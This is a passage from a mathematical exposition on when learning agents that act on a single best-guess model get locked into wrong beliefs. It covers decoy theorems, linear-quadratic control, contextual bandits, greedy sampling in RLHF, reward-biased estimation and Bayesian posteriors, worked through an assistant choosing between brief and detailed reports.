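where $\theta_0$ is the truth. The first equality holds because $\hat\phi$ is optimal under the estimate. The second is closed-loop identification: the estimate and the truth agree about everything that happens under $\hat\phi$, so they agree about its reward. Finally, no policy can earn more in the real world than the best one. A model that survives in this way therefore never promises more than the agent could really get.

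An agent that overestimates an action will try it and see evidence that the estimate was too high. Suppose H2 were true, but the assistant believed H1 because the user liked the first detailed report. It would write more detailed reports, and the user would dislike each with probability 70%. After one like and one dislike, the likelihood would be 0.21 under H2 and 0.09 under H1, so a single dislike would be enough to favour H2. The assistant would usually recover after one or two more reports. Mete and colleagues trace the practice of favouring models that promise high rewards to this asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates, which Kumar and Becker used in 1982 to design a deliberately optimistic estimator.

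### Observations that carry less and less information

In these examples the agent switches abruptly to an uninformative action, but when actions are continuous it can approach one gradually. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) gives the example of a physician who knows how patients respond to a standard dose but not how sensitive they are to changes in it. The closer the prescribed dose is to the standard one, the less the physician learns about that sensitivity.

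Their simplest model has the response $y_t = \theta x_t + \text{noise}$, where the agent chooses $x_t$. The least-squares estimate after $t$ observations is

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} x_s y_s}{\sum_{s \le t} x_s^2}.$$

In the simulation, the true $\theta$ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The agent starts with $x_1 = 1$ and then sets $x_t = \hat\theta_t - 1$. If it knew $\theta$, it would choose 1.5. If the estimate equals 1, the agent chooses zero, the response is pure noise, and the estimate stays at 1. Estimates near 1 are also hard to leave. At 1.1 the agent chooses 0.1, and the next observation adds only 0.01 to the denominator of the estimate, compared with 1 from the first.

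Of 2,000 simulated runs, 20% were near 1 after 10,000 periods, and the same 20% were still there when Keskin and Zeevi extended the runs to 30,000 periods. They also proved that the estimate converges to the truth if the sum of the $x_s^2$ grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if the sum stays finite. The second outcome has positive probability for every true value other than the uninformative one. When it occurs, the agent keeps acting and observing forever, but all its observations together contain only a finite amount of information.

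Such an agent can stay locked into a wrong model even when the world changes. Keskin and Zeevi let $\theta$ drift from 2.5 to 4.5 and back in steps of 0.001, and again 20% of the runs converged to 1. An agent that hardly acts on the world gets little evidence that the world's response to its actions has changed. They proved that this failure can still occur when $\theta$ fluctuates within fixed limits, although it disappears if $\theta$ keeps moving away from the uninformative value fast enough.

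Simulations do not always reveal the problem. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor simulated a related control problem, found that repeated least squares reached the true parameter values, and conjectured that it always would. Six years later, Lai and Robbins disproved the conjecture with a case in which the agent's actions can move to the edge of the permitted range and stay there.

### The decoy theorem

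Borkar and Varaiya's theorem describes which models an agent can end up with, but not whether it has any chance of getting stuck on a harmful one. Slivkins and colleagues answer this for the greedy agent that refits its model to its whole history by least squares. The agent chooses among $K$ actions and has a finite list of models. Each model $f$ gives every action $a$ a mean reward $f(a)$ between 0 and 1 and has a single best action. The true model $f^*$ is on the list, and the observed rewards have normal noise with variance 1.

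In symbols, a decoy is a model $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose best action $a_{\text{dec}}$ satisfies

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the truly best action. H2 is a decoy for H1, with brief reports as the decoy action.

Self-identifiability expresses the absence of decoys in terms of actions. A suboptimal action is self-identifiable if knowing its true mean reward is enough to prove it suboptimal, which means that every model on the list with the right value for that action ranks some other action higher. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal actions are. This condition is much weaker than Mandl's. If H2 predicted 60% for brief reports and 80% for detailed ones, the hypotheses would still agree about brief reports, but both would recommend detailed ones, so the assistant would choose correctly under either hypothesis.

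The theorem also needs a measure of how far apart the models are. The gap $\Gamma(f)$ is the smallest nonzero difference between $f$ and any other model on the list, over all actions. Before acting greedily, the agent receives $T_0$ observations of actions that it did not choose. The theorem has two halves:

- If the problem is self-identifiable, then the greedy agent's expected regret after $t$ rounds is at most $T_0 + (K/\Gamma(f^*))^2 \cdot O(\log t)$, whatever the initial data.
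- If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one observation of each action, then with some probability $p_{\text{dec}} > 0$ it takes the decoy action in every later round. This probability is at least $e^{-O(K/\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})^2)}$.

In the second case expected regret is linear:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \ge (t - T_0)\; p_{\text{dec}}\; \big(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\big).$$

The proof of the first half starts with an agent that keeps taking a suboptimal action. Its average reward from that action approaches the true mean, and soon every model that predicts a different mean reward for the action fits worse than the true model. The remaining models have the right mean reward for the action, and by self-identifiability they all recommend a different action. Slivkins and colleagues give the greedy rule little credit for this, since they show that any algorithm achieves sublinear regret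 on such problems if it stops taking an action once it is confident of the action's mean reward and knows that the action is suboptimal.

The second half of the argument uses two events that together keep the agent taking the decoy action. In the first, the single initial observation of every other action falls within $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})/2$ of the decoy's prediction. This is the counterpart of the disliked detailed report. In the second, the running average reward of the decoy action stays within $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})/2$ of its true mean in every later round. For any action, a rival model either makes the same prediction as the decoy or differs from it by at least $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})$. Wherever the predictions differ, the rival's is therefore further from the observed average. The decoy then has the smallest total error, so the agent takes the decoy action again. The two events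 are independent because they concern different actions, so their probabilities multiply.

The second event is unnecessary if the assistant has only H1 and H2, because no series of reactions to brief reports can distinguish them. The event would matter if the assistant also had a hypothesis under which the user liked only 20% of brief reports. An early run of dislikes might then make the assistant switch away from brief reports, and it might discover the truth by accident.

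The assistant's user gives yes-or-no reactions, so the assistant compares likelihoods instead of squared errors. Slivkins and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for agents that do this. In this version, a decoy must match the truth in the whole distribution of observations under the decoy's policy, and the agent may start with several observations of each policy. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities any two models give to the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor, which is seven for the assistant. This version covers agents that take many actions in a row before starting again, as in episodic reinforcement learning.

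### How common decoys are

The assistant's problem depends on two hypotheses giving exactly the same figure of 60%. That would be a coincidence if there were only two hypotheses, but with a long and varied list, some wrong model will usually match whatever the agent observes.

Suppose that the assistant chooses both the length and the tone of a report, and that the user's rating is the sum of their effects. A detailed report adds 0.6 and a brief one subtracts 0.6, while a formal tone adds 0.3 and an informal one subtracts 0.3. The best report is detailed and formal, with a rating of 0.9. If the assistant writes detailed, informal reports, it observes an average rating of 0.3. A decoy model, in which detail adds 0.2 and informality adds 0.1, also predicts 0.3 for these reports, but only 0.1 for detailed, formal ones. Slivkins and colleagues use this construction for linear bandits, where the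 reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. They reverse the sign of the smallest weight and shrink the weights until the predicted reward matches the observed one. This works for almost all instances with at least two features, with exceptions such as two features of nearly equal weight.

They find decoys for almost all instances of two other standard problems, Lipschitz bandits and polynomial bandits. In Lipschitz bandits, the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. For nearly any suboptimal action, there is a permitted model in which the reward peaks at that action and falls in all directions as fast as the assumption allows. In polynomial bandits, the reward is a polynomial function of a single number that the agent chooses. In some problems, the agent also sees a context before each choice, such as information about a new user. Lipschitz problems of this kind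 still have decoys in almost all instances, but linear problems have none if the contexts are varied enough.

These results use finite lists, which Slivkins and colleagues obtain by rounding rewards and parameters to a grid. All models must share the same set of possible rewards, because otherwise rounding could turn an exact match into a small difference, and a decoy would no longer count as one. For continuous families they prove a similar but less complete theorem, which requires the decoy to lie away from the edge of the family. There, the best-fitting model may keep changing forever while the best action under it stays the same, so an observer who saw only the estimates would think the agent was still learning.

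### How likely it is to get stuck

A decoy makes failure possible, but not necessarily likely. With ten actions and a gap of 0.1, $K/\Gamma^2$ is 1,000. If the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1, the lower bound on the probability of getting stuck would be $e^{-1000}$. Expected regret would still grow linearly, but the guaranteed rate would be too small to notice. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability could be very small.

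The bound is so low partly because the proof requires very specific bad luck. With a gap of 0.1, the first event occurs only if the initial observation of each other action lands in a window 0.1 wide. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of that is between about 2% and 4% per action. An agent can also get stuck after much less specific bad luck. If the actions are unrelated, each gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent has tried each once, it gets stuck whenever the best action gave 0 and another gave 1. Its estimate for the best action stays at 0 while the other action's average stays above 0, so it never tries the best action again. According to Keskin and Zeevi, Robbins had identified this weakness by 1952.

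The amount of initial data makes a large difference. Suppose the assistant had to write ten detailed reports before choosing freely. H2 would then fit best only if the user disliked at least four of them, which has a probability of 1.3% under H1. With twenty reports, the user would have to dislike at least eight, which has a probability of 0.04%. The agents in the 20% and 22% examples, by comparison, began with a single observation.

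### Slow or permanent

Small changes to the hypotheses can turn a permanent mistake into a temporary one. Let H2 predict that the user likes 55% of brief reports instead of 60%, and leave everything else unchanged. H2 still recommends brief reports, so after a disliked detailed report the assistant behaves exactly as before. But now each brief report favours H1 slightly, on average by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.55} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.45} \approx 0.005.$$

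This is the KL divergence, in nats (natural-log units), between the true reactions and those H2 predicts. H2 starts with a lead of $\ln 7$, or about 1.95 nats, so H1 catches up after roughly 380 reports at the average rate. By then the assistant has lost about 115 satisfied reactions.

The wait depends heavily on luck. H1 catches up within 100 reports in roughly one run in eight, but takes more than 1,000 in about one in fifteen. As soon as H1 is ahead, the assistant tries a detailed report, which on average provides over 150 times as much evidence as a brief one. If the user dislikes that report too, the assistant returns to brief reports and waits again, but evidence keeps accumulating and the assistant eventually settles on H1.

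The wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the two predictions:

| H2's prediction for brief reports | Average evidence for H1 per brief report (nats) | Reports until H1 catches up, at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0051 | about 380 |
| 59% | 0.00021 | about 9,400 |
| 59.9% | 0.0000021 | about 930,000 |
| 60% | 0 | never |

The regret bound for self-identifiable problems contains the same inverse square, in the factor $1/\Gamma(f^*)^2$. In theory, only the last row shows lock-in. But no assistant will write 930,000 reports for one user, so in practice a difference of a tenth of a percentage point also results in lock-in.

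The five-point difference also corrects the assistant's mistake only because the assistant is considering just two hypotheses. Suppose it has a third, H3, which predicts 60% for brief reports and 30% for detailed ones. After the disliked detailed report, H2 and H3 are tied, each seven times as likely as H1. The responses to brief reports then count against H2, but they support H3 and H1 equally. H3 becomes the best fit and stays seven times as likely as H1, so the assistant recommends brief reports for ever.

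## When is a single best guess enough?

The assistant stays stuck because brief reports hide the one fact that determines which format is better. If they hid only facts irrelevant to that choice, its wrong model would do no harm. A single best guess is also enough if something other than the agent's own choices keeps its data varied.

### What a controller can afford not to know

The state of the machine in the closed-loop example follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$ plus noise of variance 1. The true values are $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, both unknown to the controller. The loss at each step is $x_t^2 + r u_t^2$, where $r$ is the weight on commands. Under a feedback rule $u_t = k x_t$, the controller can estimate only the sum $a + bk$ from its data.

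Suppose first that commands carry no penalty, so $r = 0$. The best rule then cancels the state completely, with $k = -a/b = -1.2$. A machine with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$ would behave identically under this rule, so the controller can never rule it out. This does no harm, because both machines have the same ratio $a/b$ and therefore the same best rule. A wrong rule, however, cannot last. A controller with estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ uses $k = -\hat a/\hat b$ and predicts that the next state will be zero on average, which is true only if $1.2 + k = 0$, meaning the rule is correct.

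Now let $r = 1$. The best rule is $k = -0.79$, with an average cost of 1.95 per step. A controller whose model has $a = 0.893$ and $b = 0.5$ would choose $k = -0.614$. Under that rule, the real machine and the model both multiply the state by 0.586 at each step, so the data fit the wrong model. The average cost is then 2.10 per step, about 7% higher than under the best rule, for as long as the controller keeps this model.

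Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, state the general condition. Let $\theta$ contain the unknown parameters. A change in $\theta$ is invisible if it doesn't alter the distribution of the data under the optimal controller. An error in the estimate is harmless if the controller designed from that estimate costs no more, to second order. Controller identifiability requires every invisible change to be harmless:

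$$\ker \mathcal{I}_* \subseteq \ker \mathcal{H}_*.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_*$ is the Fisher information about $\theta$ in the data that the optimal controller generates, and $\mathcal{H}_*$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the real cost with respect to the estimate. Both are evaluated at the true value of $\theta$. The kernel of a matrix is the set of directions that it maps to zero. Liu introduced the condition in 2026 for problems in which every command is penalized, and Vignola and colleagues extended it to unpenalized commands. The machine above satisfies the condition when $r = 0$ and violates it when $r > 0$.

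Their algorithm needs a rule that is known to keep the machine stable. It follows this rule for a warm-up period and adds random noise to the commands. It then refits the model at regular intervals and uses certainty equivalence without further noise, but it returns to the initial rule for good if the state or the estimated feedback becomes too large. If controller identifiability holds, the expected regret after $T$ steps is at most

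$$C \log^2(5T),$$

where $C$ depends on the machine but not on $T$. The warm-up has to bring the estimate within a fixed distance of the truth, with a failure probability of only $1/T^2$, and this takes a number of steps proportional to $\log T$. So the single best guess is enough after some early exploration, but the theorem does not cover a controller that acts on it from the first step.

When the condition fails, regret can grow much faster. Vignola and colleagues give a family of machines with two state variables, in which an unknown $\theta$ between −0.05 and 0.05 describes how commands affect the first variable. If $\theta = 0$, the best controller sends no commands and therefore learns nothing about $\theta$. They prove that for every algorithm, the expected regret on the worst machine in the family is at least

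$$\frac{3.6\cdot 10^{-4}}{1+r}\sqrt{T} - 2.4 \qquad \text{for } T \ge 10^4.$$

The proof compares two machines with $\theta = \pm\Delta$, where $\Delta = T^{-1/4}/2$. They require opposite commands of size about $\Delta$, but such small commands provide too little information in $T$ steps to tell the machines apart. Wrong commands of this size add about $\Delta^2$ to the loss per step, for a total of order $\sqrt T$. A controller with a full posterior would face the same difficulty, so the point estimate does not cause this loss. The bound's constants are also tiny, and with free commands it is negative until about 44 million steps, so the useful result is its rate of growth.

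The problem remains in this family even when commands carry no penalty, since the bound also holds for $r = 0$. Every machine with $\theta \ne 0$ satisfies controller identifiability, but $C$ becomes arbitrarily large as $\theta$ approaches zero. A controller usually can't check the condition, because it depends on the true parameters.

A single best guess is enough when commands are free and the agent is told in which directions they push the state, even if their strength is unknown. For a pole balanced on a cart, the pole's length determines the direction, and someone can measure that with a ruler. Vignola and colleagues simulated two controllers for 700,000 steps, with 100 runs each. The regret of the controller that was given the direction was consistent with the $\log^2 T$ bound, while the regret of the one that had to estimate it grew visibly faster.

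### When the users supply the variety

Suppose the assistant serves many users and knows how expert each one is, on a scale $x$ from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert. It assumes that the average rating of each format is proportional to $x$, with a separate, unknown slope for each. Experts actually like detailed reports, and novices like brief ones. If the assistant has the slopes the wrong way round, it gives every user the wrong format, but it still collects ratings for both formats. A novice's rating of a detailed report depends on the same slope as an expert's, so the assistant can learn from it and corrects its mistake without ever experimenting.

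Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, generalise this. The agent sees a random context vector $X$, such as a description of a user, and action $i$ gives the reward $X^\top\beta_i$ plus noise. Their covariate diversity condition requires a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0,$$

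where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. A greedy agent with two actions takes the first when $X^\top(\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2) \ge 0$. The vector $u$ therefore stands for the difference between the two estimates, which may be completely wrong. Whatever the estimates are, each action is the apparent best for a group of contexts that vary in every direction, so the agent gets enough data to estimate all the coefficients. If expertise is uniformly distributed, the condition holds for the assistant with $\lambda_0 = 1/6$.

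Under this condition, and if contexts do not cluster near the boundary where both actions are equally good, the greedy agent's regret with two actions grows like $\log T$, the best possible rate. Even contexts chosen by an adversary can be varied enough if random noise is added to them. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, Kannan and colleagues (2018) let an adversary pick each context and then add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. The greedy agent's average regret still goes to zero, with bounds polynomial in $1/\sigma$. Under similar conditions, and with a known prior over the parameters, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that no algorithm beats the greedy one by more than a factor polynomial in $\log T$. These results fit the finding of Slivkins and colleagues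 that linear problems with varied contexts have no decoys.

The diversity condition fails if the assistant also allows for a constant effect of each format, so that the average rating is $c_i + \beta_i x$. The context vector is then $(1, x)$, and for $u = (-1, 0)$ no context satisfies $X^\top u \ge 0$, so the matrix is zero. If early data make the constant for detailed reports far too low, detailed reports look worse for every user despite their differences, and the assistant never writes another.

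A third action can cause the same problem even without a constant. Suppose two formats have slopes of −1 and 1, and a third has a true slope of 2 but an estimated slope of 0. For every user with $x \ne 0$, one of the first two looks better than the third. The assistant therefore never chooses the third format, although it would be best for all experts. For problems with more than two actions or without diverse contexts, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy agent succeeds with some probability. When it can fail, expected regret is linear. Kannan and colleagues find that the risk is qualitatively different when actions share parameters than when each action has its own. With shared parameters, the agent learns even about actions it never takes.

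Some evidence suggests that real data are often varied enough. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public data sets from fields such as medicine and language processing. The greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them. This suggests that deliberate exploration often loses more than it gains, though it doesn't rule out permanent mistakes.

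### Preference tuning of language models

Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model is fitted to their choices, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with high estimated rewards. They also penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. In the standard objective, the policy $\pi$ maximises

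$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(x,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the response, $R$ the reward and $\pi_0$ the reference policy. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The solution multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential factor and rescales them:

$$\pi_R(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}.$$

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, base their analysis on a simple consequence. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any estimated reward, right or wrong,

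$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi_R(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} \le e^{\eta}.$$

An ordinary greedy agent drops an action completely once another looks slightly better. Here, every response that the reference policy might give keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\eta}$ of its original probability.

In each round, their algorithm takes a random prompt and draws one response from the current policy and another from the reference policy. A person chooses between the two. The algorithm fits the reward function to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, and the next policy is the one that would be optimal if this estimate were exactly right. There is no bonus for uncertainty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret is

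$$O\big(e^{\eta}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is their Eluder dimension, which measures how often a new comparison can still be uncertain given the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for preferences that no reward function can describe, such as circular ones.

The effect of the penalty is easy to calculate for the original assistant with one user. Suppose that its reference policy chooses either format half the time, and that the reward is the probability that the user is satisfied. If the assistant wrongly believes H2, it assigns rewards of 0.6 to brief reports and 0.3 to detailed ones. It then writes detailed reports with probability $1/(1+e^{0.3\eta})$. A comparison helps it choose a format only if the two reports differ in format:

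| $\eta$ | Probability of a detailed report under H2 | Useful comparisons if both reports come from the current policy | Useful comparisons if one comes from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 9.0% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.00003% | 0.00006% | 50% |

Much of the exploration in Wu and colleagues' algorithm therefore comes from the second response. In this example, it keeps half of all comparisons useful even with almost no penalty. But the user also has to read those reference responses, and the regret does not measure their quality.

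The regret is also measured against the best penalised policy, which is not the policy with the highest reward. With $\eta = 1$ and H1 true, the best penalised policy writes detailed reports only 57% of the time and satisfies the user with 77% of its reports, whereas always writing detailed reports would satisfy the user with 90%. The regret excludes this gap of 13 percentage points, so it can grow logarithmically while regret as defined at the start grows linearly. Raising $\eta$ to 10 weakens the penalty and reduces the gap to 1.4 points, but it also raises the factor $e^\eta$ in the bound from 2.7 to about 22,000.

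### Finding the best response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses a different benchmark, temperature-zero regret. It compares the true reward of the response that the fitted reward model ranks first with the true reward of the best response. The policy that collects the data is still random. In his version of the algorithm, all the responses in a comparison come from the current policy, as in the third column of the table.

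Kang proves that the total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the process runs. The proof assumes that under every candidate reward function, the best response beats every other supported response by at least some fixed amount. Given this margin and a few further regularity conditions, any candidate that ranks the wrong response first also predicts the comparisons measurably worse than the true reward function does. The probability that such a candidate still fits best therefore falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the resulting losses add up to a finite total.

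The margin is a strong assumption because it applies to every candidate, not just the true one. A flexible reward model can usually represent rewards that are almost tied. Kang argues that people may not notice very small differences, but the model class still contains the candidates that have them. His simulations violate the condition, as he acknowledges, because the fitted class includes a reward function that ties all responses. In these simulations, with six responses and $\eta$ between 1 and 3, wrong choices had almost disappeared before round 100. He also searched for a problem with a clear best response and accepted the 47th one he tried.

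Both theorems give much weaker guarantees as $\eta$ grows, which means the penalty is weaker. For pairs of responses, the number of rounds Kang's bound allows before errors die out grows at least as fast as $e^{8\eta B}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after centring. With $B = 1/2$, this factor is 55 at $\eta = 1$ and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ at $\eta = 10$. Real learning may be much faster than these bounds suggest. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their factor $e^\eta$ is necessary. They tested their algorithm only at $\eta = 1$, where greedy sampling did about as well as methods with a bonus for uncertainty, with slightly higher regret. Neither set of simulations tests a weak penalty.

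Exploration is also limited to what the reference policy can produce. If the reference policy never writes reports with charts, the tuned policy never will either, and no comparison can reveal that the user would have liked them very much. This doesn't count as a loss in the theorems, because their benchmarks exclude such responses too. Very rare responses have nearly the same problem. At $\eta = 10$, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion can reach a probability of at most about one in 45,000, even if the reward model gives it the highest possible reward. Both theorems also assume realizability, so they don't cover a reward model with no correct setting.

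### Exploring at random

When none of these conditions holds, an agent can keep its point estimate and change how it acts, most simply by being forced to take other actions now and then. Suppose the original assistant is stuck on H2 after one disliked detailed report, and 5% of the time it chooses the format that looks worse. Satisfied reactions to the next two detailed reports would make H1 the best fit, since they multiply its likelihood relative to H2 by nine. Some of those reports may be disliked too, and with that included, the assistant needs about 57 reports on average to escape.

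Exploring at this constant rate would lose 0.015 satisfied reactions per report forever, so the probability of exploring has to shrink, for instance to $1/t$ at report $t$. The number of experiments then grows without limit, like $\log t$, while the loss per report falls to zero. A probability of $1/t^2$ would shrink too fast, because the assistant would run only about 1.6 experiments on average over an infinite future and could stop experimenting before it discovered its mistake.

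In linear control, the same balance leads to the $\sqrt T$ rate. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* shows that regret is, up to a small correction, of the same order as the sum of the squared differences between the commands sent and the optimal ones. If the controller adds noise with variance $1/\sqrt t$ to its commands, the noise adds about $2\sqrt T$ to this sum. The information from the noise grows like $\sqrt t$, so the squared error of the estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, and acting on these errors also adds on the order of $\sqrt T$. Noise that faded more slowly would make a larger contribution itself, while noise that faded faster would increase the contribution from errors in the estimate.

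The same work proves a nearly $\sqrt T$ rate for controllers that randomise their estimates instead of their commands. It also proves logarithmic regret when the controller has suitable prior information, such as which entries of the matrices are zero. According to Vignola and colleagues, Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that without such information no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding noise to a single best guess is therefore about as good as any more elaborate method in terms of growth rate alone.

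An agent can also put off exploring until it detects a need to. Greedy-First, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, acts greedily while it tests whether each action is being tried in sufficiently varied contexts. If the test fails, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. It almost always stays greedy when contexts are diverse, and its regret grows at the optimal rate even when they are not.

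### Biasing the estimate towards high rewards

Kumar and Becker's optimistic estimator of 1982 changes the estimate itself. Their method, reward-biased maximum likelihood, offsets the pessimism of the ordinary estimate with a bonus for models that predict a high reward. As Mete and colleagues write it, the agent chooses

$$p_t \in \arg\max_{p}\Big\{\alpha(t)\,\max_{\pi} J(p,\pi) + \frac1t\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\log p(s_{\tau+1}\mid s_\tau,a_\tau)\Big\}$$

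and then follows the policy that is optimal for $p_t$. Here $J(p,\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under model $p$. The size of the bias $\alpha(t)$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\alpha(t)\to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\alpha(t)\to\infty.$$

Multiplying the objective by $t$ turns the average log-likelihood into the total, and the bonus into $t\,\alpha(t)$ times the predicted reward. The second condition therefore ensures that the bonus eventually outweighs any fixed lead in log-likelihood. For the assistant stuck on H2, H2's lead is 1.95 nats. Under its own best policy, H1 predicts satisfaction with 90% of reports, while H2 predicts 60%, so H1's bonus is larger by $0.3\,t\,\alpha(t)$. With $\alpha(t) = 1/\sqrt t$, H1 overtakes H2 after 43 reports, and the assistant tries a detailed report.

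With $\alpha(t) = 10/t$, the difference between the bonuses would stay at 3. That is enough to overcome one disliked report but not two at the start, which give H2 a lead of $\ln 49 \approx 3.9$. The assistant would then write brief reports forever.

The first condition matters when the optimistic model is wrong. If H2 is true, each detailed report provides on average 1.03 nats of evidence against H1. With $\alpha(t)$ fixed at 1, the bonus for H1 grows by 0.3 with every report, so the assistant has to keep writing detailed reports about 29% of the time to cancel it. With $\alpha(t) = 1/\sqrt t$, it writes only about 29 detailed reports in its first 10,000.

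Kumar and Becker proved that under both conditions the model converges to the truth and the policy to an optimal one, in the sense of long-run averages. The agent may occasionally return to a wrong model, but the share of time it spends there goes to zero. Unlike random exploration, the bonus makes the agent try only actions that are optimal under some model that still fits reasonably well. However, *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* notes that finding an optimistic model is computationally difficult even for linear systems, because it requires solving many non-convex optimisation problems, whereas adding random noise is trivial. Mete and colleagues avoid this search by training a neural world model with an extra loss term that shifts its predictions towards high rewards, and they report better scores than with DreamerV3 alone.

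## Does keeping a full posterior prevent lock-in?

An agent with an exact posterior never discards the true hypothesis, however unlucky its data or poor its choices, but it may never act on it. For example, the assistant can give H1 a probability of one in eight and still write brief reports forever. Whether an agent escapes lock-in depends on how it uses its posterior to choose actions.

### The truth keeps its weight

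Assume realizability, and let $w_t$ be the posterior probability of the true hypothesis after $t$ steps. When the agent takes action $a$ and sees outcome $y$, Bayes' rule multiplies $w_t$ by $P^*(y \mid a)/M_t(y \mid a)$. Here $P^*$ is the true probability of the outcome, and $M_t$ is the average prediction of all the hypotheses, weighted by the current posterior. The inverse $1/w_t$ changes by the opposite ratio, so its expected next value is

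$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right] = \sum_y P^*(y \mid a)\,\frac{1}{w_t}\,\frac{M_t(y \mid a)}{P^*(y \mid a)} = \frac{1}{w_t}\sum_y M_t(y \mid a) \le \frac{1}{w_t},$$

where the sums run over the outcomes that can really happen. The expected inverse never rises, whichever action the agent takes.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale. If it is also nonnegative, Ville's inequality limits how high it can climb: the probability that it ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. With $c = 1/\delta$, this gives

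$$P\big(w_t \le \delta\, w_0 \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta.$$

So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the truth never falls below $\delta$ times its prior value.

In the assistant example, the prior odds are even, so the inverse weight of H1 starts at 2. If H1 is true, the user likes a detailed report with probability 90%, which raises the weight of H1 to 75% and lowers the inverse to 4/3. A dislike lowers the weight to 12.5% and raises the inverse to 8. The average inverse after the report is $0.9 \times 4/3 + 0.1 \times 8 = 2$, the same as before it. A weight of 5% corresponds to an inverse of 20, so if H1 is true, the probability that its weight ever drops that low is at most 2/20, or one in ten.

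The guarantee keeps the true model's probability from falling below a minimum, but it doesn't make that probability rise. After one disliked detailed report, H1 stays at 12.5% no matter how many brief reports follow. Keeping the full posterior helps only if the agent takes that 12.5% into account when choosing how to act.

### Three ways to use one chance in eight

A myopic Bayesian agent compares the expected rewards of the two formats. At 12.5%, a detailed report satisfies the user with probability

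$$0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.875 \times 0.3 = 0.375,$$

compared with 0.6 for a brief one. The agent writes a brief report, learns nothing from it, and faces the same comparison next time. In general, a detailed report is worth more than a brief one only if H1 has a probability above one half, which is also when H1 is the better-fitting model. With even prior odds and one detailed report to start, the myopic Bayesian assistant therefore makes exactly the same choices as the maximum-likelihood one. It also has the same 22% probability of getting stuck.

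With other numbers, averaging can help. Suppose H2 predicts that the user likes 50% of detailed reports, and the user has liked one and disliked one. H2 now fits better, so the MAP assistant switches permanently to brief reports. The myopic Bayesian gives H1 a probability of 26% and values a detailed report at 0.606, so it keeps writing them. Averaging can also do harm. If H2 predicts that the user likes 10% of detailed reports and the prior probability of H1 is 55%, the MAP assistant starts with detailed reports and learns from them, while the myopic Bayesian values them at 0.54 and never writes one.

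A planner also counts what it could gain later. From the original 12.5%, one detailed report costs it $0.6 - 0.375 = 0.225$ in expected satisfaction. Even if that report settled the question completely, the planner would switch formats only when H1 turned out to be true, for an expected gain of $0.125 \times 0.3 = 0.0375$ per round. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the value of each later round, the trial cannot pay if

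$$0.225 \ge 0.0375\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \le \frac{6}{7}.$$

A discount factor of 6/7 corresponds to looking about seven reports ahead. The planner has to look further ahead than that, because one report doesn't settle the question. Solving its problem numerically gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.92, or roughly thirteen reports.

More patience makes lock-in rarer but doesn't eliminate it. By the same calculation, a planner stops experimenting by the time the probability of H1 falls to $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is just under 1% for $\gamma = 0.99$. Three dislikes at the start bring H1 down to 0.3%, so this planner gets stuck with probability at least one in a thousand. By the supermartingale guarantee, an assistant that starts from even odds and gives up on detailed reports only when H1 falls below 1% does so wrongly in at most 2% of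 cases.

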